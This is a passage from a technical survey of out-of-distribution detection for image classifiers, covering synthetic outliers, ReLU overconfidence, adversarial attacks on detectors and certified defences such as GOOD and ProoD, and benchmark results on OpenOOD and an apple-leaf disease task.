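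### Generated outliers that are really ID, and outliers without images

A generator may also produce "outliers" that show an ID class, and training on these makes a network more likely to reject familiar inputs. *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources* (2023) introduced ATOL to reduce this problem. ATOL trains the network on a practice task where artificial ID data and artificial outliers come from separate regions of the generator's input space, so that the two groups do not overlap. Training also brings the features of real ID images close to those of the artificial ID data, so that what the network learns carries over to real images.

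*BootOOD* (2025) makes artificial outliers by altering the features of ID images, so it needs neither a generator nor an outlier collection. It trains a small additional output to distinguish outliers from ID images by the length of the feature vector, which should be shorter for outliers.

Another approach describes outliers in words. Liznerski and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million images with their captions. They compared each test image with two phrases, "a photo of" followed by the name of the normal class, and "a photo of something". The better the second phrase matched, the more anomalous they considered the image. Without any training examples, this method outperformed earlier anomaly detectors on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They caution that CLIP's training data may include the kinds of object that count as anomalies in the test.

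*Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses a language model to name classes that look similar to the ID classes but are not among them. The detector then checks whether an image matches one of these names better than the name of an ID class. This can provide near outliers for a specialised classifier without collecting photographs, but it depends on how well the image model can match the names to images.

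### Whether synthetic outliers match real ones

Hendrycks and colleagues found that real outliers worked much better than GAN images. Results with transformed images support synthetic outliers more strongly. The OEST paper has no results for real outliers on its CIFAR benchmarks, but its results can be compared with the real-outlier results of Wan and colleagues, described earlier. Both papers use a ResNet-18 and the OpenOOD test collections. Their average FPR95 for softmax confidence without outlier training differs by at most 0.01 points on each group of test outliers, so they almost certainly use the same networks, images and measure.

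The next table averages the figures in the OEST paper over the same groups. Wan and colleagues describe ID as the positive class, while OpenOOD uses OOD. The figures could follow either convention, but the comparison holds under both.

| ID data | Test outliers | Softmax confidence | Energy | VOS | OEST* | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 48.2 | 61.3 | 57.0 | 26.8 | 19.8 |
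| CIFAR-10 | Far | 31.7 | 41.7 | 40.4 | 9.6 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 54.8 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 58.6 | 30.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 58.7 | 56.6 | 53.7 | 29.6 | 54.8 |

On far-OOD images, OEST* did better than both outlier exposure with real images and the softer outlier targets of Wan and colleagues. Its advantage over outlier exposure was large for CIFAR-100, where its FPR95 on house numbers was 8.04%, compared with 51.84% for outlier exposure. VOS did much worse.

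Real outliers appear to do better on near-OOD images, but for CIFAR-100 their advantage comes from Tiny ImageNet, which also supplied the training outliers. On CIFAR-10 images, neither OEST* (69.94%) nor outlier exposure (61.26%) improved on a network trained without outliers (58.91%). Tiny ImageNet probably improves the CIFAR-10 average in the same way.

The comparison also depends on the network and the quality of the real outliers. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure did much better when Wan and colleagues used a Wide Residual Network. Ming and colleagues obtained an average of 19.54% with outliers from low-resolution ImageNet, although they used another architecture and different test collections. Transformed images can therefore match or beat one realistic set of real outliers on this benchmark, but nobody has shown that they beat the best available set.

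OEST trains a network to give blurred, noisy and rotated versions of ID photographs a high energy, which may make the detector more likely to reject such pictures even when the classifier would label them correctly. The benchmark's ID test images are clean, so its results would not show these false alarms. An operator whose camera sometimes produces blurred or tilted pictures would need to test for them separately, or leave those transformations out of training.

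## Inputs far from all data and inputs altered by an adversary

Outlier training shapes a detector's scores only near the examples it uses, so an input far from all of them can receive almost any score. An input very close to a training outlier can also receive almost any score if someone has altered it slightly to make the detector accept it. The FPR95 figures below treat ID inputs as positive. The size of an alteration is the maximum change allowed to any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

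### Why confidence rises far from the data

Most image classifiers use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its logits are a linear function plus a constant, $f(x) = Vx + a$. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this to work out what happens when an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$:

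1. Beyond some value of $\alpha$, the input stays in the same region for good, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex.
2. From there on, the logit of class $i$ is $\alpha\, v_i \cdot x + a_i$, where $v_i$ is row $i$ of $V$. It is a straight line in $\alpha$ with slope $v_i \cdot x$.
3. The logit with the largest slope pulls ahead of every other logit in proportion to $\alpha$, so softmax confidence tends to 1.

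The result holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical rows of $V$ in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. They also point out that ODIN's temperature does not help, because a temperature of 1,000 only means that the input must be moved about a thousand times further. A reject class adds one more logit, which helps only in directions where that logit grows fastest.

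Hein and colleagues consider only softmax confidence, but the argument extends to energy. Let $s$ be the largest slope and $a$ the constant that goes with it. Far out, the largest logit dominates the energy:

$$E(\alpha x) \approx -\alpha s - a$$

The energy falls without limit if $s$ is positive and rises without limit if every logit falls. For example, if a two-class network has logits $(r, 0.5r)$ at distance $r$ from the origin along one ray and $(-0.5r, -r)$ along another, the energy falls without limit along the first ray and rises without limit along the second.

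| Distance | Confidence, both rays | Energy, first ray | Energy, second ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | -1.47 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.993 | -10.01 | 4.99 |
| 100 | 1.000 | -100.00 | 50.00 |

A detector that accepts energies below -5 would flag the first input at distance 1 but accept it at distances 10 and 100. Along the second ray, energy gives the right answer and confidence gives the wrong one.

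The first ray is probably more typical of ordinary classifiers. As an earlier section showed, cross-entropy training with weight decay tends to keep the average logit nearly constant. If it were exactly constant, the logits' slopes along the ray would add up to zero, so the largest would be positive unless all were zero. Energy training can change the average logit, so it could make all logits decrease far from the data, but its loss does not require this where there are no training examples.

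The theorem matters less in practice for images, because colour values are bounded. It applies directly to unbounded inputs, such as some sensor readings. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, moved CIFAR-100 images in random directions, well beyond valid colour values, and measured the confidence of several CIFAR-10 networks. Even networks with low confidence on the original images became fully confident far away. The only exceptions were GOOD and ProoD, two methods with certified bounds described below.

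### Building density models into the classifier

Some older architectures do not have this problem. In a radial basis function network, each unit responds only near a stored training point, so all the logits tend to zero far from the data. Hein and colleagues proved that the network's confidence then tends to $1/K$.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, obtained the same behaviour from an ordinary network by adding two density models, one for ID data and one for auxiliary outliers. Their method is called CCU, for Certified Certain Uncertainty. Its output is

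$$q_y = r\,p(y \mid x) + \frac{1-r}{K}, \qquad r = \frac{g_{\text{in}}(x)}{g_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda\, g_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the network's softmax output and $g_{\text{in}}$ and $g_{\text{out}}$ are the two densities. This has the same form as the ideal output under outlier exposure, but here the densities are explicit parts of the model.

Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians. Training keeps every outlier Gaussian at least twice as wide as the widest ID Gaussian. Wider Gaussians decay more slowly with distance, so far from the data $g_{\text{out}}$ is much larger than $g_{\text{in}}$ and $r$ tends to zero. In a one-dimensional example, the ID density is a single Gaussian of width 1 and the outlier density is a single Gaussian of width 2, both centred at zero. If $\lambda = 1$ and a ten-class network assigns probability 1 to one class everywhere, CCU's confidence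 is 0.70 at the centre, 0.38 at distance 2 and 0.104 at distance 4.

For any $\epsilon > 0$, the theorem gives an explicit distance from the training data beyond which no class probability exceeds $(1+\epsilon)/K$. A second result bounds the confidence throughout a ball around a given input. Meinke and Hein tested this second bound on 200 images of uniform noise. Around each image, they found the largest ball in which CCU's confidence is provably at most 1.1 times the uniform value, then searched that ball for inputs that other detectors would accept. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, every ball contained an input on which outlier exposure was more confident than on the median CIFAR-10 photograph.

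CCU lost little accuracy on CIFAR-10, where its test error was 5.8%, compared with 5.6% for an ordinary network and 4.7% for outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100 its error was 25.9%, compared with 23.3% for an ordinary network and 24.7% for outlier exposure, so the claim of no loss in accuracy is overstated there. CCU detected unaltered out-of-distribution inputs about as well as outlier exposure did. With SVHN as the out-of-distribution data, CCU's AUROC was 98.2% against 98.8% for networks trained on CIFAR-10, and 94.2% against 93.5% for networks trained on CIFAR-100.

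The guarantee is of little use near real photographs, because mixtures of Gaussians are too crude to tell one kind of photograph from another. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) found in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* that CCU's bounds were vacuous for small changes to individual colour values.

### How much small changes harm a detector

The outlier exposure loss does not cover the images immediately around each training outlier. A CIFAR-sized image has 3,072 colour values, and tiny changes to all of them can add up. Suppose the gap between one logit and the others changes by 0.1 per unit of each colour value. Shifting every value by 0.01 in whichever direction widens the gap then adds about 3 to it, enough to raise the confidence of a uniform ten-class output from 0.10 to about 0.7.

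Chen and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 detectors, averaged over six collections of outliers. For the "corrupted" column, they made 75 versions of each outlier with ordinary defects such as blur and noise, and kept the one the detector scored as most in-distribution. The "altered" column uses deliberate changes of up to 8/255. All figures are FPR95 in percent.

| Detector | Clean | Corrupted | Altered |
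|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 50.54 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| ODIN | 21.65 | 99.37 | 99.99 |
| Outlier exposure | 3.66 | 56.25 | 99.94 |
| ACET | 12.28 | 66.93 | 74.45 |
| ATOM | 1.69 | 25.26 | 20.55 |

Outlier exposure goes from accepting one outlier in 27 to accepting nearly all. The corruption results may matter more to an operator who does not expect an adversary, although choosing the worst of 75 versions is much harsher than corruption that occurs by chance.

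Energy training is no more robust. Meinke and colleagues tested Liu and colleagues' published CIFAR-10 network on images altered by at most 0.01, a barely visible change. Its AUROC on house numbers fell from 99.3% to 0.0%.

### Training on worst-case outliers

One defence is to train on altered outliers. Hein and colleagues proposed ACET (Adversarial Confidence Enhanced Training), which searches around each outlier for the nearby image with the highest confidence and then lowers the confidence there. They used noise images as outliers, while later versions use photographs. ATOM applies the same principle to a network with an extra outlier class:

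$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} -\log p(K+1 \mid x')\Big]$$

The maximum is over all images $x'$ within the allowed change. Chen and colleagues approximate it with a search and alter only half of each batch so that the network also learns from clean outliers. Without ATOM's selection of hard outliers, FPR95 on altered outliers was about 24 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 32 points higher on CIFAR-100.

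With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, ATOM's FPR95 was 38.72% on altered outliers but 93.15% on corrupted ones, so training against one kind of change gave little protection against another.

ATOM has no robustness guarantee, and it proved much less robust than Chen and colleagues had reported. Meinke and colleagues attacked the published networks with a stronger search and a smaller perturbation limit of 0.01. On house numbers, the AUROC was 8.6% for ATOM's CIFAR-10 network and 0.2% for its CIFAR-100 network. Chen and colleagues had reported averages of 88.94% and 88.03% over their six collections. The published ACET network for CIFAR-10, which had scored much worse than ATOM in the original comparison, kept an AUROC of 87.6% on house numbers.

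Such errors are easy to make because the training tends to flatten the network's output around outliers. An attack that follows the gradient of the score then finds no direction to move in, even if a harmful change exists further away. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that the detector is robust, which is the main argument for certified bounds.

### Certified bounds around each outlier

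GOOD, the method of Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, computes an upper bound on the network's confidence over all allowed changes to an input. It uses interval bound propagation, which replaces every number in the network with a lower and an upper bound. Suppose a unit doubles one input and subtracts another. If the inputs are 0.50 and 0.30, each uncertain by 0.01, the output is 0.70 and must lie between 0.67 and 0.73. The upper bound of 0.73 comes from the first input's upper bound, 0.51, and the second input's lower bound, 0.29. Repeating this through every layer gives bounds on the differences between logits.

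If $u_{kl}$ is the upper bound on $f_k - f_l$, with $u_{kk} = 0$, then everywhere within the allowed change

$$\text{confidence} \le \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{-u_{kl}}}$$

If no logit in a ten-class network can exceed another by more than 0.5, the network's confidence cannot exceed 15.5%. Training reduces the largest upper bound on these logit differences for auxiliary outliers.

Minimising the worst-case bound for every outlier harmed detection on unaltered images for CIFAR-10, probably because some auxiliary outliers from Tiny Images show CIFAR-10 classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore also trained a version that minimises the bound only for the 80% of outliers in each batch that are easiest to certify. For the rest, it lowers confidence only on the unaltered image.

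The next table gives results for CIFAR-10 networks tested on CIFAR-100 images, with changes of up to 0.01. "Attacked" AUROC uses the most harmful changes that a search found, and "guaranteed" AUROC uses the computed bounds. The true worst-case AUROC lies between these two values.

| Method | Accuracy | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outlier training | 90.1 | 84.3 | 13.0 | – |
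| Outlier exposure | 90.7 | 92.4 | 11.0 | – |
| GOOD, 80% of outliers | 90.1 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| GOOD, all outliers | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

These guarantees are weak in absolute terms, since random scores would give an AUROC of 50%. Results were much better when the ID data were house numbers, which look less like the outliers. With changes of up to 0.03, the version that covers all outliers guaranteed an AUROC of at least 97.3% on every test collection, and its accuracy was 96.3%.

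The bounds become loose in deep networks, so GOOD needs a fairly shallow network. GOOD's CIFAR-10 accuracy is about five points below that of a standard ResNet. When Meinke and colleagues tried to train GOOD on CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed below 25%.

### A certified ID-versus-outlier classifier

ProoD (Provable out-of-Distribution detector) avoids this loss of accuracy by certifying only a small additional network, which outputs the probability $s(x)$ that an input is ID rather than an outlier. Meinke and colleagues combine this output with the main classifier's softmax output as in CCU, with $s(x)$ in place of $r$.

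Since $p(y \mid x)$ cannot exceed 1, a certified upper bound $\bar s$ on the small network's output limits the combined confidence to $\bar s + (1-\bar s)/K$. With ten classes and $\bar s = 0.3$, the limit is 0.37, whatever the main classifier outputs.

Meinke and colleagues first train the small network, using interval bounds for changes of up to 0.01 around outliers. They then keep it fixed and train the main classifier through the combined output with the outlier exposure loss. The main classifier already gives a nearly uniform output on a clean outlier, but it may fail to do so on an altered one, in which case the small network limits the confidence of the combined output.

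They also force all the weights in the small network's last layer to be negative. The ReLU values feeding into that layer cannot be negative, so if any of them grows along a ray, $s(x)$ tends to zero and the combined confidence tends to $1/K$. ProoD therefore also addresses overconfidence far from the data. The theorem requires at least one of these values to grow, and a search found no directions that break this condition.

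The table compares CIFAR-10 detectors trained with OpenImages as the outliers. The adversary can again change inputs by up to 0.01. The three numbers in each set are the clean, attacked and guaranteed AUROC, in percent.

| Method | Accuracy | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 94.91 | 91.1 / 0.9 / – | 97.3 / 0.0 / – |
| ACET, retrained | 93.43 | 86.0 / 4.0 / – | 99.3 / 4.6 / – |
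| ATOM, retrained | 93.63 | 78.3 / 21.7 / – | 94.4 / 24.1 / – |
| GOOD, 80% of outliers | 87.39 | 76.7 / 57.1 / 47.1 | 90.8 / 76.8 / 43.4 |
| ProoD's small network alone | – | 62.9 / 57.8 / 57.1 | 72.6 / 66.4 / 65.6 |
| ProoD | 94.99 | 89.8 / 46.8 / 46.1 | 98.3 / 54.1 / 53.3 |

ProoD keeps the accuracy of outlier exposure and detects unaltered OOD inputs nearly as well. Its AUROC under attack is almost equal to its guaranteed AUROC, so a stronger attack could not lower it much further. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, accuracy was also unchanged, but the guaranteed AUROC was only 17.3% on CIFAR-10 images and 19.7% on images of house numbers.

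An AUROC guarantee does not help much at the threshold an operator would normally use. On all the main test collections, ProoD's guaranteed upper bound on FPR95 was 99.9% or 100%, and actual attacks raised FPR95 to at least 98.7%. GOOD's bound was also 100%, but attacks raised its FPR95 on house numbers only to 48.8%.

A step in ProoD's training partly explains this. Before training the main classifier, Meinke and colleagues add a constant to the small network's logit so that the network does not reduce confidence on ID images too much. For CIFAR-10 the constant is 3, which multiplies the odds of being ID by about 20. This would raise an outlier's certified limit on $s$ from 0.3 to 0.90, for example, and its combined confidence could then reach 0.91. That is lower than the confidence of many ID images, which helps the AUROC, but it may well be above a threshold that accepts 95% of them.

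### Lowering the energy of synthetic outliers

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* (Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2025) alters outliers mainly to improve ordinary detection. The method starts with about 10,000 synthetic images from a generative network trained only on ID data. During training, it alters each image in a single step that lowers the image's energy, then applies the outlier exposure loss to the result. The step size is 0.5. If the colour scales are the same, this is 50 times the change that GOOD and ProoD allow on CIFAR-10.

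Accuracy fell from 94.6% to 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.5% to 74.8% on CIFAR-100. The next table gives AUROC with energy as the score, averaged over eight collections of clean outliers.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 86.9 | 81.8 |
| Outlier exposure | 93.8 | 84.4 |
| Outlier exposure with random noise added | 96.6 | 91.1 |
| Outlier exposure with lowered energy | 96.8 | 93.7 |

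Adding random noise to the outliers gave most of the improvement over ordinary outlier exposure, especially on CIFAR-10. Two of the eight test collections consist of noise, which may favour both methods that alter the training images.

Botschen and colleagues also report greater robustness to altered outliers, with an AUROC that stayed above chance at every size of alteration they tried. But they tested only a single-step attack, and the experience with ATOM shows how misleading results from a weak attack can be. Their method also does not guarantee a limit on confidence or energy.

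### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Later evaluations still show a large gap between performance on clean and attacked inputs. For detection without class labels, *RODEO* (2025), which trains on altered outliers chosen to suit the ID data, reports an average detection performance of 83.7% on clean inputs and 63.5% under attack. In the same tests, EXOE, a detector that uses CLIP, fell from 86.5% to 0.3%, so a large pretrained model gives no protection by itself.

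*HALO* (2025) also considers attacks on ID inputs that could make a detector reject them, a threat that GOOD and ProoD deliberately exclude. In a two-dimensional example where perfect robustness is possible, *HALO* finds that training a classifier to resist attacks on its class predictions does not make its outlier detection robust. It argues that training must include altered versions of both ID data and outliers. Botschen and colleagues, however, found that altering ID data as well as outliers significantly harmed performance.

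*Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) detects outliers by searching around each input for the lowest familiarity score. It relies on the observation that small changes reduce the scores of outliers more than those of ID inputs. ODIN instead changes the input to raise the score, and relies on the scores of ID inputs rising more. The two observations are hard to reconcile in general, so which one holds may depend on the score and on how the network was trained.

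*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still describes detector robustness as underexplored. A more recent defence, *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026), uses random noise to stabilise scores and tests them on OpenOOD's near and far outliers. More noise makes the detector more robust but less sensitive. The attacks in these tests take 40 steps and follow the gradient of the underlying score, so an attack designed against the complete defence might do more harm.

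## The limits of outlier data collected offline

Outlier exposure and energy training usually rely on outliers collected before the classifier is deployed. Katz-Samuels and colleagues point out two limits of such offline data. The outliers may differ from the unfamiliar inputs the classifier meets later, so the detector may miss those inputs. Collecting outliers also takes a lot of work, because someone must remove every example that belongs to an ID class. In practice, a network may also learn to recognise where the outliers came from rather than what they show, and suitable outliers may be scarce or become unavailable.

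### Mismatch and the work of cleaning

Suppose the outliers collected for a CIFAR-10 classifier are photos of furniture, food and buildings, but users later send it pictures of tractors. The trained score compares how common an input is in the ID data with how common it is among the collected outliers. A tractor is rare in both, and it looks more like a truck than a sofa, so the detector may well accept it as ID.

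Zou and colleagues make the same objection. They argue that outlier training depends on how representative the outliers are, and that it can bias a detector towards the kinds of outlier the detector saw in training. They also object to the amount of computation it needs, but this objection is weak against the basic methods, which can fine-tune a small network in minutes.

To build an outlier set for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues started with the 800 ImageNet categories that are not in Tiny ImageNet, because it was one of their test sets. They cleaned this set further by using WordNet, a database of word meanings, to find and remove 203 categories related to CIFAR classes. The remaining 597 categories form a training set called TIN-597.

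This procedure works only because every ImageNet picture has a category label. With unlabelled web photographs, someone has to inspect the images or rely on a classifier to find the ID ones. Any that remain train the detector to reject ID inputs. The filtering is also specific to one list of classes. If the operator of a CIFAR-10 classifier adds a bicycle class, they also have to remove the bicycles from the outlier data.

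### Learning the source instead of the content

Even a clean outlier set can teach a network the wrong distinction. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, separate two kinds of similarity between images. Perceptual similarity is about how images look, and semantic similarity is about what they show. Together they give four cases, with the names that Mukhoti and colleagues use:

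| | Familiar class | Unfamiliar class |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar look | In-distribution | Near OoD |
| Unfamiliar look | Shifted | Far OoD |

Suppose the ID images all belong in the top left cell and the training outliers all belong in the bottom right. A network can then separate the two groups perfectly either by content or by resolution, compression or style, and the training loss is equally low in both cases. The two rules differ only in the other two cells, for which the network has no training examples. A detector that relies on style accepts an unfamiliar object in a familiar style and flags a familiar object in an unfamiliar style. The network described earlier that learned to recognise resizing methods made this kind of mistake.

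Mukhoti and colleagues generated two kinds of test images. One generative network changed how an image looked while keeping its class, and another produced images that looked familiar but belonged to no known class. They treated disagreement within an ensemble of classifiers as a sign that an image's class was unfamiliar. This measure is imperfect because the classifiers may rely on style.

Leading detectors did consistently worse on the generated images than on the standard test sets, where a vision transformer had reached an AUROC of about 96% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. The main detectors tested were ensembles and vision transformers rather than networks trained with outlier exposure. The results therefore show that the two cells are difficult, but not whether outlier training makes them harder.

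### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

80 Million Tiny Images, which supplied the outliers for much of the early research, is no longer officially available. Its three creators announced on 29 June 2020 that they had taken it offline, according to Fox News' *MIT pulls massive AI dataset over racist, misogynistic content* (2020). The collection held 79.3 million pictures scraped from search engines. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that its labels included racist and sexist slurs and that some of the pictures were pornographic and taken without consent. The creators apologised and asked researchers to stop using the collection and delete their copies. Gizmodo Australia reported that they ruled out a corrected version because there were too many images to check by hand and the images, at 32×32 pixels, were too small.

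The usual replacement is 300K Random Images, a small subset of the same collection containing 300,000 pictures. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich provide it in *Outlier Exposure*, the code repository for their paper. They removed pictures that belong to CIFAR, Places or LSUN classes, along with those that had "divisive metadata". According to the software library pytorch-ood, the set is often used for auxiliary data. The repository still links to a copy of the full collection.

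The replacement contains less than 0.4% of the original pictures, but this should matter little for detection, since the original experiments needed only 50,000 outliers. The pictures that Hendrycks and colleagues removed matter more. The original outliers could include trucks or cats, and the new set should contain far fewer of these. It should also contain fewer scenes like those in Places365 and LSUN, two common test sets, so testing on them is stricter. Results from the two outlier sets are therefore not directly comparable.

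Researchers can take outliers from ImageNet or OpenImages instead of the withdrawn collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, as several of the papers above do. But the ID data in most of these experiments still come from that collection, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are subsets of it.

### How OpenOOD separates training and test outliers

OpenOOD v1.5 is a useful test of mismatch because its training and test outliers share no categories. In the first version of OpenOOD, some categories appeared in both sets, which Zhang and colleagues say "silently turned OOD detection into a trivial supervised classification problem".

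Version 1.5 uses TIN-597 as the outliers for both CIFAR datasets. For ImageNet-200, whose ID data is 200 of ImageNet's thousand classes, it uses the other 800 classes. The benchmark also reserves separate outliers for tuning, such as 20 Tiny ImageNet classes for the CIFAR tests. Each result is an average over three training runs, except on ImageNet-1K, which uses all thousand classes as ID data. The first version used only one run.

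The rule keeps the categories separate but allows the images to come from the same source. TIN-597 shares no categories with Tiny ImageNet, but both come from ImageNet, while the CIFAR images do not. A CIFAR classifier could therefore detect Tiny ImageNet pictures by features that ImageNet photographs share, regardless of the objects they show.

The benchmark has no training outliers for ImageNet-1K, for which Zhang and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that it is hard to find images that do not overlap with the test outliers. One test set alone, SSB-hard, covers 980 further categories from a larger version of ImageNet. The second is that no relevant method had succeeded on ImageNet-1K. The *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials* likewise report that the inventors of outlier exposure could not make it work on ImageNet-1K at the usual resolution of 224×224 pixels, although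 it worked on the smaller images of Tiny ImageNet. Hopfield Boosting and RecOE have since produced good results on ImageNet's thousand classes with auxiliary outliers, which weakens the second reason, but separate outliers are still hard to find.

### Where outlier exposure helps on OpenOOD

The next table gives AUROC in percent, with the standard deviation over three runs. All results use a ResNet-18. RMDS is a post-hoc variant of the Mahalanobis score that subtracts the input's distance to the ID data as a whole, and it uses no outliers. MixOE, described earlier, blends ID images with outliers. Dashes mark omitted figures.

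| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.03 ± 0.25 | 90.73 ± 0.43 | 80.27 ± 0.11 | 77.76 ± 0.44 | 83.34 ± 0.06 | 90.13 ± 0.09 |
| Energy, post-hoc | 87.58 ± 0.46 | 91.21 ± 0.92 | 80.91 ± 0.08 | 79.77 ± 0.61 | 82.50 ± 0.05 | 90.86 ± 0.21 |
| RMDS, post-hoc | 89.80 ± 0.28 | 92.20 ± 0.21 | 80.15 ± 0.11 | 82.92 ± 0.42 | 82.57 ± 0.25 | 88.06 ± 0.34 |
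| Outlier exposure | 94.82 ± 0.21 | 96.00 ± 0.13 | 88.30 ± 0.10 | 81.41 ± 1.49 | 84.84 ± 0.16 | 89.02 ± 0.18 |
| MixOE | 88.73 ± 0.82 | 91.93 ± 0.69 | 80.95 ± 0.20 | – | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure clearly improves on softmax confidence, raising AUROC by 6.8 points on near-OOD images and 5.3 on far-OOD images. On CIFAR-100 the gains are 8.0 and 3.7 points, but the far-OOD results vary a good deal between runs, and RMDS does slightly better on far-OOD images without using any outliers. On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure gains only 1.5 points on near-OOD images and loses 1.1 on far-OOD images. On all three datasets, it also lowers classification accuracy by about half a point.

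Zhang and colleagues conclude that outlier data help mainly when the test outliers resemble the training ones. The near-OOD result for CIFAR-100, an average over CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, fits this explanation well. In later tests by Wan and colleagues, outlier exposure caught nearly all Tiny ImageNet pictures but missed most CIFAR-10 pictures. If its AUROC on Tiny ImageNet was also close to 100% here, the average of 88.30% means that its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was about 77%, which is lower than the near-OOD average of softmax confidence. Nearly all the gain would then come from Tiny ImageNet, which shares a source with the training outliers.

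Gains are largest where the training outliers and the test data come from the same source, but they also occur where the sources differ. The far-OOD test sets for CIFAR-10 contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes, none of them from ImageNet, and AUROC still rose by more than five points.

The ImageNet-200 results suggest that the relation between the outliers and the ID data also matters. The ID images and training outliers both come from ImageNet, so the network has to tell them apart by content rather than by source. This is harder and may be why the near-OOD gain is so small, even though one of the near-OOD test sets also comes from ImageNet. The larger images and greater number of classes could also contribute.

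Other methods that train on TIN-597 gained less from it. MixOE was only slightly better than softmax confidence on CIFAR-10, within about one or two standard deviations, and it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.25% to 75.13%. These test sets do not measure the fine-grained detection that MixOE was designed for. MCD, which trains two classifiers to disagree on outliers, did worse than softmax confidence on CIFAR-100, at 77.07% for near-OOD and 74.72% for far-OOD images.

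Some methods that use no outlier data also did better than outlier exposure on far-OOD images. LogitNorm, which fixes the length of the logit vector during training, reached 96.74% on CIFAR-10. The post-hoc score ASH reached 93.90% on ImageNet-200 but only 78.49% on CIFAR-10. An operator who expects mostly far-OOD inputs may not need an outlier collection, but the best alternative depends on the dataset.

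### Familiar classes in an unfamiliar style

A detector can also fail by flagging familiar objects that merely look different. Zhang and colleagues test this with what they call full-spectrum detection. They add three kinds of altered image to the ID test data and count all of them as ID, because their classes have not changed:

- ImageNet-C has corruptions such as noise and blur, and supplies 10,000 images across 15 types and five levels of severity.
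- ImageNet-R shows the same kinds of object in other styles.
- ImageNet-V2 contains newly collected photographs of the same classes.

The table shows how AUROC changes for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. Each cell gives the near-OOD figure, then the far-OOD figure, in percent. GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients, and SHE compares an input's features with a stored pattern for its predicted class.

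| Score | Ordinary ID images only | Altered ID images included |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 76.02 / 85.23 | 60.79 / 72.32 |
| GradNorm | 72.96 / 90.25 | 62.70 / 83.49 |
| SHE | 73.78 / 90.92 | 61.21 / 83.04 |

Near-OOD AUROC fell by more than ten points for most detectors. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a serious fault, because a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a blurred dog unknown. That describes the task correctly, but the harm to an operator is less clear. The classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76.18% to 54.35%, so the classifier would have mislabelled many of the unfamiliar-looking ID images even if the detector had accepted them.

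Training on altered copies of ID images with their correct labels reduced the problem. With AugMix, which mixes several alterations of each image, the near-OOD AUROC of SHE rose from 61.21% to 69.66%. OEST, described earlier, instead trains the network to treat altered ID images as outliers.

None of these ImageNet-1K detectors used auxiliary outliers, so the results do not show how outlier exposure affects the problem. If the outliers differ from the ID data in style, outlier exposure could well make the problem worse by teaching the network to treat an unfamiliar style as a sign of an outlier.

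### A classifier for apple diseases

Most of this evidence comes from general collections of small photographs. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Devesh Shah, May 2026) applies the same methods to a more practical task, classifying photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as showing one of four diseases. The classifier is a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on 8,527 leaf photographs.

Shah compared outlier exposure and energy training with an explicit outlier class. All three used the same 1,600 training pictures from ImageNet-O, a collection of objects outside ImageNet's thousand classes that ImageNet classifiers tend to misclassify with high confidence. The test outliers were photographs of cars, textures and flowers. Another version was trained without outliers and replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each disease, so that the network could reject every class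 at once.

Each cell gives AUROC and then FPR95, both in percent. Shah does not state which kind of input counts as positive, so the FPR95 figures can be compared only with each other.

| Method | Accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 93.4 | 48.2 / 100.0 | 77.5 / 94.2 | 41.5 / 100.0 |
| Energy, post-hoc | 93.4 | 51.6 / 99.5 | 77.7 / 95.6 | 40.4 / 99.6 |
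| Separate outputs | 94.2 | 75.1 / 90.4 | 84.4 / 66.0 | 79.4 / 74.5 |
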